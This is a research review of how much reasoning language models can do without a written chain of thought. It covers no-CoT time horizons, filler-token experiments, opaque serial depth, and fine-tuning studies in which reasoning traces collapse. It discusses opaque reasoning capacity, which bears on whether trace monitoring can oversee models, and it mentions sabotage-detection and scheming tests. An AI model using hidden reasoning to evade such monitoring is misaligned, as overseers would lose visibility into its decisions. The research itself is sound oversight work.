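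$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln t + b)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. The slope $a$ is negative because models do worse on longer tasks. The curve crosses 50% where $a \ln t + b = 0$, so the horizon is $e^{-b/a}$. A hypothetical model with a slope of −0.5 and a horizon of 3 minutes would solve two thirds of 45-second problems and one third of 12-minute problems.

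The human times are for people working with a calculator, pencil and paper. Ward and colleagues used recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and asked it for estimates.

They also measured difficulty without relying on how long people take. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, attempted each question eight times, and they used the number of tokens in its shortest successful trace as the question's difficulty. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved.

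Ward and colleagues estimate GPT-5.5's time horizon at about 3 minutes of human time and its token horizon at about 1,500 o3-mini reasoning tokens. The time horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691) and the token horizon every 437 days (341 to 571).

With no thinking, GPT-5.5 correctly answers about half the questions for which o3-mini's shortest successful trace is about 1,500 tokens long. A long trace from one model is therefore poor evidence that another model needs a trace for the same question. The 1,500-token figure may be too low, since an immediate answer is an unusual format for a reasoning model and better prompting might improve its accuracy.

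Progress has been about twice as fast with written steps as without them. METR found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks, and the two trends diverged after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the improvement since then to written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but it suggests that models depend on their traces more than before for the hardest tasks they can do, even though they can now answer many easier questions without them.

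### Doubts about the human times

Some of the benchmarks test factual recall, so the horizon partly measures memory. Ward and colleagues accept this but think the overall figure is still meaningful because many of the questions rely heavily on reasoning.

Relying on Claude's time estimates is a larger concern, because many of the benchmarks that most influence the result have no measured times. Using only questions with measured times gives almost the same doubling time, 349 days, which is reassuring. But the confidence interval then runs from 166 to 1,883 days, so the measured data alone are consistent with doubling times from about six months to about five years.

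Critics also pointed out that all the tasks in the headline set that take people more than half an hour come from SHADE-Arena, where the model reads a record of an AI agent's work and judges whether the agent committed sabotage. Leading models do well on these tasks, so Claude Opus 4.7 did better on tasks that take people about an hour than on tasks that take about five minutes. This is likely because people spend much of the hour reading, whereas a transformer processes the whole record in parallel. If so, an hour-long reading task would be much easier for a model that can't write anything down than an hour-long algebra task.

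Leaving out any one benchmark doesn't change the doubling time much. The horizons of individual models are less certain. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, so three minutes is only a rough estimate.

### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of the test

Ward and colleagues' trend implied a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), and members of the Think Fast team ran it on 37 of their benchmarks four days later. They reported in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) that it scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5.

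With so few failures, the curve no longer gives a usable horizon. The fitted slope was only −0.276, and the curve predicts 80% success on one-minute tasks and 50% on tasks of two and a half hours. Because the curve is so flat, a small change in the data moves the 50% point by hours. The 95% interval started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit.

To constrain the curve, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate fell to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. Changing the number and length of the imaginary tasks gave estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. The team guesses 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from maths alone.

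A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* objected that nothing in the data justifies assuming zeros, and that Astra might well solve half of a new set of two-to-four-hour tasks. The commenter would conclude only that the horizon, if Astra has one, is probably above 8 minutes. That seems right, because the upper limit of an hour comes almost entirely from the assumed zeros.

The accuracy figures need no such assumption:

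| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM1k) | 84% | 97% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Multiple-choice questions on shell commands | 100% | 100% |
| Test-case prediction (code) | 54% | 98% |
| Hash | 4% | 20% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
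| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Some of Astra's lead may come from a new system prompt that told it to answer in "immediate-recall mode", but the prompt alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

The ability to answer without written steps has grown at a similar pace in every domain, with doubling times between 246 and 387 days, but it varies widely even within a domain. GPT-5.5 is perfect at arithmetic but fails most competition problems, and its coding scores range from 4% to 100%. Astra's horizon is about 24 minutes on competition maths, 13 minutes on turning English into shell commands, 90 seconds on sudoku and 15 seconds on KenKen. In sudoku and KenKen, each deduction constrains the next, so the number of dependent steps probably matters more than the subject or the time a person needs.

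### Filler tokens as a control

Filler tokens give a model extra positions to compute over but no written results. If they raise accuracy, some of the benefit of a written trace might come from its length alone.

Lanham and colleagues found no gain from filler text in 2023, but newer models do improve. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, showed this in December 2025 with about 900 fairly easy competition maths problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. Dots, nonsense Latin and repeating the problem several times worked about as well. The gain remained when the prompt described the filler as a distraction, so the model was probably not just responding to an encouraging instruction. The problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt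 couldn't rule out that filler helps only with that.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, extended the test to 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including counting, digits of pi, animal names and the word "pause" over and over. Their tasks were four-digit multiplication, calculations with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. They varied the number of solved examples in the prompt from none to 20, and used the same 1,000 problems for every setting within a task. The largest gains were about 13 points. These are some of the results with ten solved examples and counting from 1 to 100 as the filler:

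| Model | Nested arithmetic: without → with filler | Multiplication: without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

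Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but this figure is unreliable because the responses counted probably came from easier problems. The model often reasoned in writing despite being told not to, and Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses. With Opus 4.5, they prevented written reasoning by supplying the first word of the reply themselves, which the interface for Opus 4.6 does not allow.

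The choice of filler made a large difference. For Opus 4.5, nearly every kind helped, and counting helped most. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting when the prompt had ten solved examples. Digits of pi and random numbers lowered its multiplication score with no solved examples but were among the best fillers with five or ten. For Qwen3.5-397B, animal names cut multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero because the model produced very long outputs instead of short answers. A fall in accuracy after replacing a trace with filler could therefore come from the filler itself.

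Baherwani and colleagues also found conflicting evidence on whether models use the extra positions to work on the question. Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points when they repeated the word "pause" after a multiplication problem, but only 1.6 when they put the same filler before the problem, where its positions could not yet contain anything about the question. One would expect this difference if the model computes parts of the answer in the filler.

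In Qwen3-235B, by contrast, counting raised multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% when the prompt had no solved examples. Baherwani and colleagues then masked attention so that the filler had no access to anything before it, including the question. Accuracy was still 60.7%, so calculations about the question can't explain the gain. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model spread its attention, or helped by shifting the position of the answer.

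Reinforcement learning with filler did not strengthen the effect. Qwen3-235B came to use some fillers clearly more often than others, but the fillers gave it no lasting advantage in tests.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that counting to 500 before answering raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths from 77.1% to 89.5%, which removed more than half of its errors. The gain on GPQA Diamond was 3.7 points. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, counting to 10 lowered accuracy by 14.2 points. If the maths gain comes from extra computation, then many of the problems Astra fails when it answers at once can be solved with more token positions and no written intermediate results.

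### Why a long enough chain must pass through text

Filler adds positions that the model processes in parallel, but it barely lengthens the chain of operations in which each can depend on the one before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this precise with the idea of opaque serial depth. They take it from circuit complexity, the study of how quickly a computation could finish if any number of operations could run at the same time.

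A network's depth is the number of elementary operations on the longest path from input to output. An elementary operation, such as one addition or one multiplication, combines at most two numbers. Adding four numbers has depth 2, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding $n$ numbers has depth $\log_2 n$, rounded up.

Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

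- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero, for a depth of 2.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies four values by weights (1), adds them up (2) and replaces a negative result with zero (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them up, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. The same kind of count for the largest Gemma 3 model gives $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. Adding 1,000 filler tokens to a 1,000-token prompt therefore raises the bound by 20 operations, less than 0.2%.

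If every circuit of reasonable size for a task is deeper than the model's opaque depth, the model can't complete the task in a single pass, whatever its weights. It has to do part of the computation through text, which is the only way to pass information from a late layer back to an early one. Under widely believed conjectures, such tasks exist. One example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues is planning a sequence of actions whose outcomes are partly random, which very shallow circuits can't solve in general.

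Circuits are restricted to a reasonable size because otherwise a table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a low-depth circuit. Such a table would need exponentially many entries, so it doesn't show how a real model could work.

None of this shows how much a trained model does in one pass. The bound counts single additions and multiplications, and one step that a person would recognise as reasoning may take thousands of them. Training also has to find weights that use the available depth. The bound may also be loose, because it comes from one known circuit and a shallower one might compute the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives figures about 28% higher than their hand calculations for the same Gemma models.

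### Chains of dependent steps

A small puzzle shows why some tasks seem to need written steps, and why appearances can mislead. The table gives a next number for each number from 1 to 8:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

The task is to start at 1 and follow the table four times. A model that writes its steps can do one look-up per pass, producing 4, 6, 2, 7. If it has to answer at once, it must do all four look-ups in a single pass, each in a later layer than the one before. This is even harder when the table consists of memorised facts. If the second fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first, the pass is already beyond that layer when the model needs the second fact.

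There is a shortcut, however. The model could work out, for all eight numbers at the same time, where two steps lead:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps on | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Using the new table twice takes 1 to 6 and then 6 to 7, which is the same answer. Each further round doubles the number of steps a table covers, so ten rounds are enough for a chain of 1,024. This takes more total work but much less depth, and transformers are good at parallel work. A task that people solve as a long chain may therefore have a shallow solution.

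Subramani tested chains of facts on Astra and on OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with newly written questions to guard against memorised answers. One question starts from Belgrade. The model has to recall which inventor gave the city's airport its name, count the letters in the surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Harder versions replaced "Belgrade" with a description that the model first had to resolve:

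| Description of the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river flowing through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river flowing through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the fall to 20% is too large for that. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the length of the chain probably caused the fall. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five such steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

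Subramani estimates that people who know the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes. Astra mostly fails the longest of them, but it solves about half of the competition problems that take people 24 minutes. The time a question takes people is evidently a poor guide to how many dependent steps it needs.

Depth doesn't predict Astra's improvement either. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues approximate it as

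$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17)$$

with $L$ layers, activations of dimension $D$ and a text of $T$ tokens. With $D$ = 8,192 and $T$ = 131,072, a model with 120 layers has a depth of 10,320. A model that runs 60 layers twice has exactly the same depth. OpenAI can therefore rerun some of Astra's layers and still keep its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as its chief scientist said.

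Subramani suspects that rerunning layers helps because a fact stored in an early layer becomes available again on the second run. The second run also receives the model's full internal state, which holds far more information than one written token. Subramani says OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra being more intelligent, not to the repeated layers. Public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, because no one outside OpenAI can compare Astra with a version that runs each layer only once.

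## Fine-tuning on chemistry answers that lack traces

Most of the tests so far stop a finished model from writing its reasoning traces. Traces can also disappear as a side effect of fine-tuning on answers that lack them. A company adapting a reasoning model to its own work often has only such answers.

Twist and colleagues call this "reasoning-trace collapse". Their May 2026 study measures how often traces survive fine-tuning. In several of their runs, the traces disappear completely while accuracy on the new task rises by 17 to 25 points, but they acknowledge that the study does not establish whether traces cause the answers.

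### The models, the data and the tests

The team fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo-3-7B, NVIDIA's Nemotron-7B, and Llama-R1-8B, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on text that R1 generated.

Twist and colleagues trained on 2,674 multiple-choice chemistry questions from *SciKnowEval* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a science benchmark that sorts about 70,000 questions into five levels. The chemistry questions come from the third level, which tests deduction and calculation rather than recall. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, had already added an explanation to each question by sampling up to eight responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o and keeping one that reached the correct answer. Each training target is therefore a written explanation followed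 by a final answer. The explanation still shows the model a chain of thought, although the target has no trace.

Training ran for three passes over the data, or about 2,000 steps of four examples each. It used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Every 100 steps, the team tested the model on 256 held-out chemistry questions, 256 GSM8K problems and 256 Python problems from EvalPlus. The model always picked its most likely next token, and question and output together could take up to 32,768 tokens. The figures below average two training runs with different random seeds.

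### What each training format rewards

Twist and colleagues compared five formats for the training data:

- **Omitted block.** The explanation follows the question directly. Every token counts towards the loss, so the model learns to begin its answer without opening a thinking block.
- **Empty block.** The two thinking markers, with nothing between them, come before the explanation. Every token counts, so the model learns to open a block and close it at once.
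- **Masked block.** The text is the same as in the empty-block format, but the loss skips the block. The question and the explanation still count.
- **Response only.** The text is the same again, but the loss skips the question as well as the block.
- **Teacher traces.** OpenAI's GPT-5-mini writes a trace for each example, and the model learns to reproduce it before the explanation.

The empty block can be a large part of what the model learns from. *Preserving the trace* (Li and Debnath, 2026), a post from the cloud company Crusoe, gives an example from a set of customer messages to a bank, where the answer is a short label. Only nine tokens in the example count towards the loss, and three of them form the empty block. After training on this data, the share of Qwen3-4B-Thinking outputs with a trace fell from 100% to zero.

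The chemistry explanations are much longer, so the empty thinking block is a far smaller share of the tokens. This does little to stop the model from learning to skip its trace, because whether it thinks at all depends mainly on the first token after the opening marker. Once the closing marker becomes the most likely choice there, a model that always picks the most likely token will leave the block empty every time. The same model, sampled with some randomness, might still write a trace fairly often, so a rate of 0% in these tests doesn't mean that it has lost the ability to write one.

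With the block masked, training doesn't reward the model for leaving it empty, but the model still learns to write chemistry explanations after an empty block. ms-swift's *Qwen3 Best Practices*, a guide to a popular training toolkit, recommends masking. It also offers the alternative of adding the command "/no_think" to every training question, so that the model associates the empty block with the command. Li and Debnath point out that masking works only if the model's formatting template produces an empty block. The template for Google's Gemma 4 leaves the block out, so there is nothing to mask.

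GPT-5-mini wrote the teacher traces. It was given both the question and the full target response, and was prompted for a concise summary of the steps that lead to the answer. The traces are therefore short justifications of a known answer, without the searching of a real attempt. The teacher produced usable traces for 90% of the examples, and the rest stayed in the data without traces.

### Splitting accuracy by whether there is a trace

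*ThinkPack*, the software that Twist and colleagues wrote for the study, sorts each output into one of four categories: valid, empty, missing or truncated. A valid trace is complete, contains some text and can be separated from the answer. A trace counts as missing if the software finds none, and as truncated if it begins but never closes. The categories describe only structure, so a valid trace can still be wrong or irrelevant.

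The team also reports conditional accuracy, which is accuracy on just the responses with a valid trace. Together with overall accuracy and the valid rate, it determines how the remaining responses did:

$$A = v\,a_v + (1-v)\,a_r$$

Here $A$ is overall accuracy, $v$ is the valid rate, $a_v$ is conditional accuracy, and $a_r$ is accuracy on the rest. After training on the empty-block format, Llama-R1-8B scored 43.2% on chemistry. It wrote a valid trace for 70.9% of the questions and got 45.7% of those right, so

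$$a_r = \frac{43.2 - 0.709 \times 45.7}{0.291} \approx 37.1\%$$

About half of these other responses had an empty block, and the other half had no block. None had a truncated trace.

The gap of nearly nine points doesn't establish how much the trace helped this model. The 37% rests on only about 75 responses per run, and applying the same interval method as Twist and colleagues gives a range of about 26% to 50%, which includes 45.7%. The model also wrote traces for some questions and not others, without random assignment, so the two groups contain different questions. A bigger test would not fix this. The gap understates the trace's contribution if the model skips traces mostly on easy questions, and overstates it if the model skips them mostly on questions it can't handle anyway.

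Qwen3-8B, also trained on the empty-block format, scored 67.4% on EvalPlus, with a valid rate of 92.0% and a conditional accuracy of 73.2%. Multiplying the last two gives 67.3%, so the remaining 8% of responses scored close to zero. Nearly all of them (7.6% of the total) had truncated traces, and only 0.4% had empty blocks. The truncated responses failed because the model started thinking and never produced a program, so the near-zero score doesn't measure how well Qwen3-8B codes without a trace.

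### Chemistry

The table gives accuracy and then the valid rate, both in percent, at the end of training.

| Training format | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-R1-8B | Nemotron-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.9 / 73.0 | 23.8 / 83.6 | 32.4 / 57.4 | 34.0 / 73.0 |
| Omitted block | 52.3 / 0.0 | 19.9 / 59.2 | 54.5 / 0.2 | 53.5 / 0.0 |
| Empty block | 54.1 / 0.0 | 22.9 / 61.5 | 43.2 / 70.9 | 51.4 / 0.0 |
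| Masked block | 42.8 / 81.4 | 20.7 / 61.9 | 41.8 / 61.7 | 44.3 / 75.4 |
| Response only | 45.1 / 83.0 | 31.8 / 71.3 | 38.9 / 53.7 | 50.0 / 82.0 |
| Teacher traces | 50.8 / 99.2 | 10.9 / 23.6 | 55.3 / 98.2 | 44.7 / 97.9 |

The 95% intervals for the chemistry accuracies mostly extend about 7 percentage points in each direction. Twist and colleagues calculated a 97.5% interval for each run and averaged the end points, which allows for both runs failing on the same questions. The intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of test questions, but not the variation between training runs. Every format was tested on the same 256 questions, so a question-by-question comparison would have been more precise, but the study doesn't include one.

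Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing traces under both unmasked formats, and Llama-R1-8B did so when the block was omitted. In both Qwen runs with the empty block, the valid rate had fallen to about 10% by step 400, before the model had seen the whole training set once, and it reached zero by step 700. Higher learning rates sped up the loss of traces, while lower ones delayed it but also reduced the gains in chemistry. The larger Qwen3-14B, trained once per format, also lost its chemistry traces under both unmasked formats.

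Part of the gain in accuracy came from Qwen finishing more of its traces. Before training, Qwen never finished 27% of its chemistry traces, and those responses scored zero. If it had finished them all and answered as well as it did on the others, it would have scored 39.6%. Finishing therefore accounts for about 11 of the 25 points gained, and the rest presumably reflects what Qwen learned about the questions.

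These results show that Qwen3-8B can learn to answer over half of these questions without a reasoning trace. They don't show whether the original Qwen3-8B could do without one, because the study never tested the original models on chemistry questions with their thinking blocks emptied. The fine-tuned model had also learned to write an explanation before its answer, so it could reason there instead. A stricter test would train the model on the answers alone.

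Qwen scored 43% to 45% with the masked formats, compared with 52% to 54% without traces. Most of the difference comes from the 16% to 18% of responses in which Qwen did not finish its trace. Its conditional accuracy was 52.5% with the masked block and 54.1% with response-only training, about the same as the traceless models' accuracy on all the questions.

Conditional accuracy can be misleading, as the results for Llama-R1-8B show. Response-only training gave it the highest conditional accuracy of any format, 66.9%, but the lowest overall accuracy, 38.9%. By the formula above, its responses without a valid trace were right only about 6% of the time. Almost all of those responses were classified as missing a trace. The omitted-block model was also missing traces on nearly every question, but it scored 54.5%.

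An accuracy of 6% on multiple-choice questions is far worse than guessing, so most of these responses probably contained no usable answer. The original Llama-R1-8B showed the same pattern: traces were missing on 43% of chemistry questions, and its accuracy on those was about 6%. The other three original models had no missing traces on chemistry, but 16% to 27% of their traces were truncated. Some of Llama's "missing" traces may have been unfinished thinking without a recognisable opening marker. Twist and colleagues checked 100 outputs by hand and agreed with the software every time, which is evidence against this explanation, but only some of the 100 can have come from Llama.

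### Maths

On GSM8K, which has nothing to do with chemistry, the four models behaved very differently:

| Training format | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-R1-8B | Nemotron-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 95.3 / 98.4 | 96.5 / 99.6 | 85.9 / 93.8 | 94.5 / 100 |
| Omitted block | 96.3 / 96.3 | 41.4 / 44.9 | 69.9 / 58.6 | 92.4 / 99.4 |
| Empty block | 79.5 / 60.2 | 74.8 / 79.7 | 70.1 / 100 | 93.0 / 99.8 |
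| Masked block | 96.5 / 99.8 | 64.8 / 69.3 | 71.7 / 100 | 94.7 / 100 |
| Response only | 96.5 / 99.6 | 49.8 / 52.5 | 77.5 / 99.0 | 92.6 / 100 |
| Teacher traces | 96.7 / 99.6 | 21.1 / 21.9 | 68.4 / 100 | 92.8 / 100 |

Qwen lost 16 points with the empty-block format, although its conditional accuracy was 98%. Twist and colleagues suggest that models in this position may be forgetting to reason before they answer, but the breakdown of Qwen's outputs suggests a different explanation. Of its responses, 60.2% had a valid trace, 21.7% had an empty block and 18.2% had a truncated trace. Responses with valid traces account for 59.2 of its 79.5 points of accuracy, and the other responses account for the remaining 20.3.

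Truncated traces scored almost nothing wherever the published figures allow a check. If this was also true here, the empty-block responses contributed 20.3 of a possible 21.7 points, an accuracy of about 93%. Even if the missing trace caused every error among them, that would explain only 1.4 points of the 16-point fall. The rest comes from traces that Qwen started but did not finish, whose share rose from 1.6% to 18.2%.

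The responses with empty thinking blocks probably still included some working or explanation. Lei and colleagues found visible working in nearly all GSM8K responses from models with thinking turned off, and fine-tuning on the chemistry data had just trained Qwen to explain before answering.

Qwen kept 96% of its GSM8K traces when the training data omitted the thinking block, even though it had stopped writing traces for chemistry. One likely reason is that Qwen3 already uses an empty block to signal that thinking is off, as sample outputs in the ms-swift guide show. Training on thousands of empty blocks without the usual command may have taught the model to turn thinking off more generally.

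Llama-R1-8B's accuracy fell whether or not it kept producing valid traces. It scored 85.9% before training. After training, it scored 69.9% with the omitted-block format, which left valid traces on 59% of the problems, and 70.1% with the empty-block format, which left them on every problem. Accuracy also fell with the masked-block and teacher-trace formats, which preserved every trace. Training evidently made Llama's reasoning worse, or made the model worse at using it, and comparing accuracy before and after training cannot separate this from the effect of losing the trace.

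In the omitted-block run, Llama correctly answered 76% of problems with a valid trace and about 61% of those without one. This 15-point gap may mostly reflect which problems received a trace rather than a benefit of thinking, because the empty-block run had a trace for every problem and did no better overall.

Olmo-3-7B's traces were almost never empty or missing, but many broke off before they were finished. A separate breakdown of one run shows why. On chemistry, with the omitted-block format, 41.8% of traces were truncated, nearly all at the length limit. On GSM8K, 55.1% were truncated, but only 0.4% had reached the limit. In nearly all the other truncated traces, Olmo ended its response while still inside the thinking block.

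Twist and colleagues suggest that Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning may have interacted badly with the new training, though they did not test this. Olmo's output format may also have contributed. Its template inserts the opening marker automatically, so every response starts inside a thinking block. A model that has learned to write an explanation and an answer and then stop might do so inside the block and never close it. The scoring would then give no credit for a correct answer, and part of the fall from 96.5% to 41.4% would be an artefact. This can't be the whole explanation, because the teacher traces include the closing marker and still produced Olmo's worst result.

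### Code

Accuracy on EvalPlus changed much less:

| Training format | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-R1-8B | Nemotron-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 65.6 / 93.8 | 74.2 / 99.2 | 66.8 / 91.4 | 67.6 / 89.8 |
| Omitted block | 70.5 / 93.8 | 71.7 / 97.3 | 58.4 / 68.6 | 66.4 / 88.5 |
| Empty block | 67.4 / 92.0 | 71.1 / 88.3 | 60.9 / 93.2 | 66.6 / 87.7 |
| Masked block | 68.8 / 93.0 | 71.7 / 96.9 | 64.1 / 91.6 | 67.6 / 89.5 |
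| Response only | 68.4 / 92.4 | 73.4 / 97.7 | 63.9 / 90.2 | 71.1 / 93.2 |
| Teacher traces | 68.6 / 92.0 | 71.9 / 97.7 | 66.2 / 97.1 | 66.6 / 87.5 |

Few of these differences are meaningful, because the intervals extend about 7 points either way. Llama's accuracy fell the most, from 66.8% to 58.4% with the omitted block. It wrote no trace for 31% of the problems and solved about 38% of those, compared with 67.5% of the problems where it wrote one.

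Olmo gives the opposite result. With the empty-block format, 9.4% of its responses had an empty block. If its few truncated responses all failed, the responses with an empty block were right about 77% of the time, slightly more often than those with a trace (72.3%). But only about 48 responses across both runs had an empty block, and Olmo may have left it empty on easier problems. The disagreement between the two models is also a good reason not to treat either gap as a measure of how much a trace helps with coding.

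Traces for code probably survived because the chemistry training data is so unlike programming problems. When the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a coding dataset with empty blocks, the loss of traces was clearest on EvalPlus. When they used maths problems, valid traces quickly disappeared on GSM8K, and also on chemistry, but mostly survived on code. These were single runs, but they suggest that traces disappear mainly on questions resembling the new data. A developer who checks a fine-tuned model only on standard benchmarks could miss this loss.

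### Teacher traces compared with loss masking

Training on teacher traces preserved the thinking block most reliably for three of the four models. On chemistry, Qwen, Llama and Nemotron wrote valid traces for 98% to 99% of questions after training on teacher traces, compared with 54% to 83% after either kind of masking. These differences are much too large to be due to chance.

The advantage in accuracy is less consistent. Llama scored 55.3% on chemistry with teacher traces and 39% to 42% with masking. Qwen's advantage was 6 to 8 points, which is within the margin of error. Nemotron scored 44.7% with teacher traces, about the same as with the masked block and 5 points lower than with response-only training.

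Qwen's advantage also seems to have little to do with the content of the teacher's reasoning. Its conditional accuracy was 51.2% with teacher traces, no higher than with masking. The main difference is that Qwen finished almost all its traces, probably because the teacher's were short.

The comparison between teacher traces and no traces is among the most informative in the study because both kinds of model finish nearly every response and write an explanation, so neither truncation nor the selection of questions distorts the result much. Qwen scored 50.8% when trained on teacher traces and 52.3% when trained with the block omitted, Llama scored 55.3% and 54.5%, and Nemotron scored 44.7% and 53.5%. Putting a short trace before the explanation gave none of the three a clear gain on chemistry. This result applies to brief summaries written by a teacher that already had the answer, and the models'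 own long traces might have helped more.

Olmo did very badly after training on teacher traces, scoring 10.9% on chemistry and 21.1% on GSM8K. Much of the damage came late in training. Its best chemistry checkpoint scored 32.0% on chemistry and 60.4% on GSM8K. These scores are somewhat inflated because the team picked the checkpoint using the same test questions, but stopping earlier would clearly have helped.

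Shenfeld and colleagues tried another remedy, self-distillation, on the same Olmo model, using medical questions whose answers had no traces. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data reduced the model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average output from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. In self-distillation, the model learns from a copy of itself that receives a worked answer to each question. The model writes its own responses without that answer, then learns to match the copy's token probabilities on them. This raised accuracy to 43.7%, with an average output of 4,180 tokens. Shenfeld and colleagues credit the method with preserving the model's reasoning style. But it also changed how the model learned the medical material, so the 20-point difference from ordinary fine-tuning can't be attributed to the preserved traces alone. Average length also doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning shortened all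 the traces, removed some or cut some off midway.

### The traces that survive

A valid trace could fit the format without containing sound reasoning. To check, Twist and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge 100 of Qwen's valid GSM8K traces from before fine-tuning and 100 from after, assessing each step without seeing Qwen's final answer. It judged 94% of the earlier traces and 92% of the later ones correct. The traces that remained valid after fine-tuning were evidently still sound, but this doesn't establish whether they determined the answers.

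In one empty-block run, the number of GSM8K problems for which Qwen produced both a valid trace and a correct answer fell from 162 to 152 over the last 400 steps. About 147 of the final 152 were also among the initial 162. The overlap between the two sets, measured as the share of problems in either set that are in both, stayed between 0.85 and 0.89. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.44.

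Twist and colleagues conclude that the high conditional accuracy comes from a stable core of problems. That stability also makes conditional accuracy a poor measure of what the trace contributes. Some overlap between checkpoints is natural, since they are close together and the model decodes without randomness. But if Qwen keeps writing traces for the same problems, something about those problems probably prompts it to, and that could also make them easier to solve.

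## Training with the thoughts and without them

Fine-tuning accidentally removed the traces from Twist and colleagues' models. Other researchers have deliberately trained pairs of models on the same questions, one with the thoughts and one without. The results depend heavily on who wrote the answers left after the thoughts are removed.

### ether0 and its control

ether0 is a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters from the research organisation FutureHouse. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe how they made it from Mistral-Small-24B, an ordinary chat model, in four stages:

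1. They had DeepSeek-R1 attempt some of the problems, shortened its traces, and trained the Mistral model on 14,021 of them. R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks. They kept traces with wrong answers anyway, because earlier work suggested that a student can still learn useful habits from them.
2. They trained seven specialist models by reinforcement learning, each on one group of related tasks. A specialist attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely.
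3. They gathered about 186,000 correct responses from the specialists, leaving out those with poor reasoning, and trained one general model on these together with the R1 traces.
4. They gave the general model a final round of reinforcement learning on all the tasks.

The answers are molecules or reactions written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is written CCO, for its two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, with the hydrogens left out.

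The control is a second model trained on the stage-three data with the thoughts deleted. Narayanan and colleagues define the thought as everything except the SMILES answer, so the control doesn't write a visible solution in which it could reason. This makes it a stricter test than NoThinking or the chemistry fine-tuning by Twist and colleagues, whose models still learned to write explanations.

The model with thoughts did better on most tasks, but by very different amounts:

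| Task | What the model has to do | Gain from training with thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | Propose a molecule with a given formula | Large |
| Functional group | Do the same, but include one to three named groups of atoms | Large |
| IUPAC name | Turn a systematic chemical name into SMILES | Modest |
| Reaction prediction | Give the main product of a reaction | Modest |
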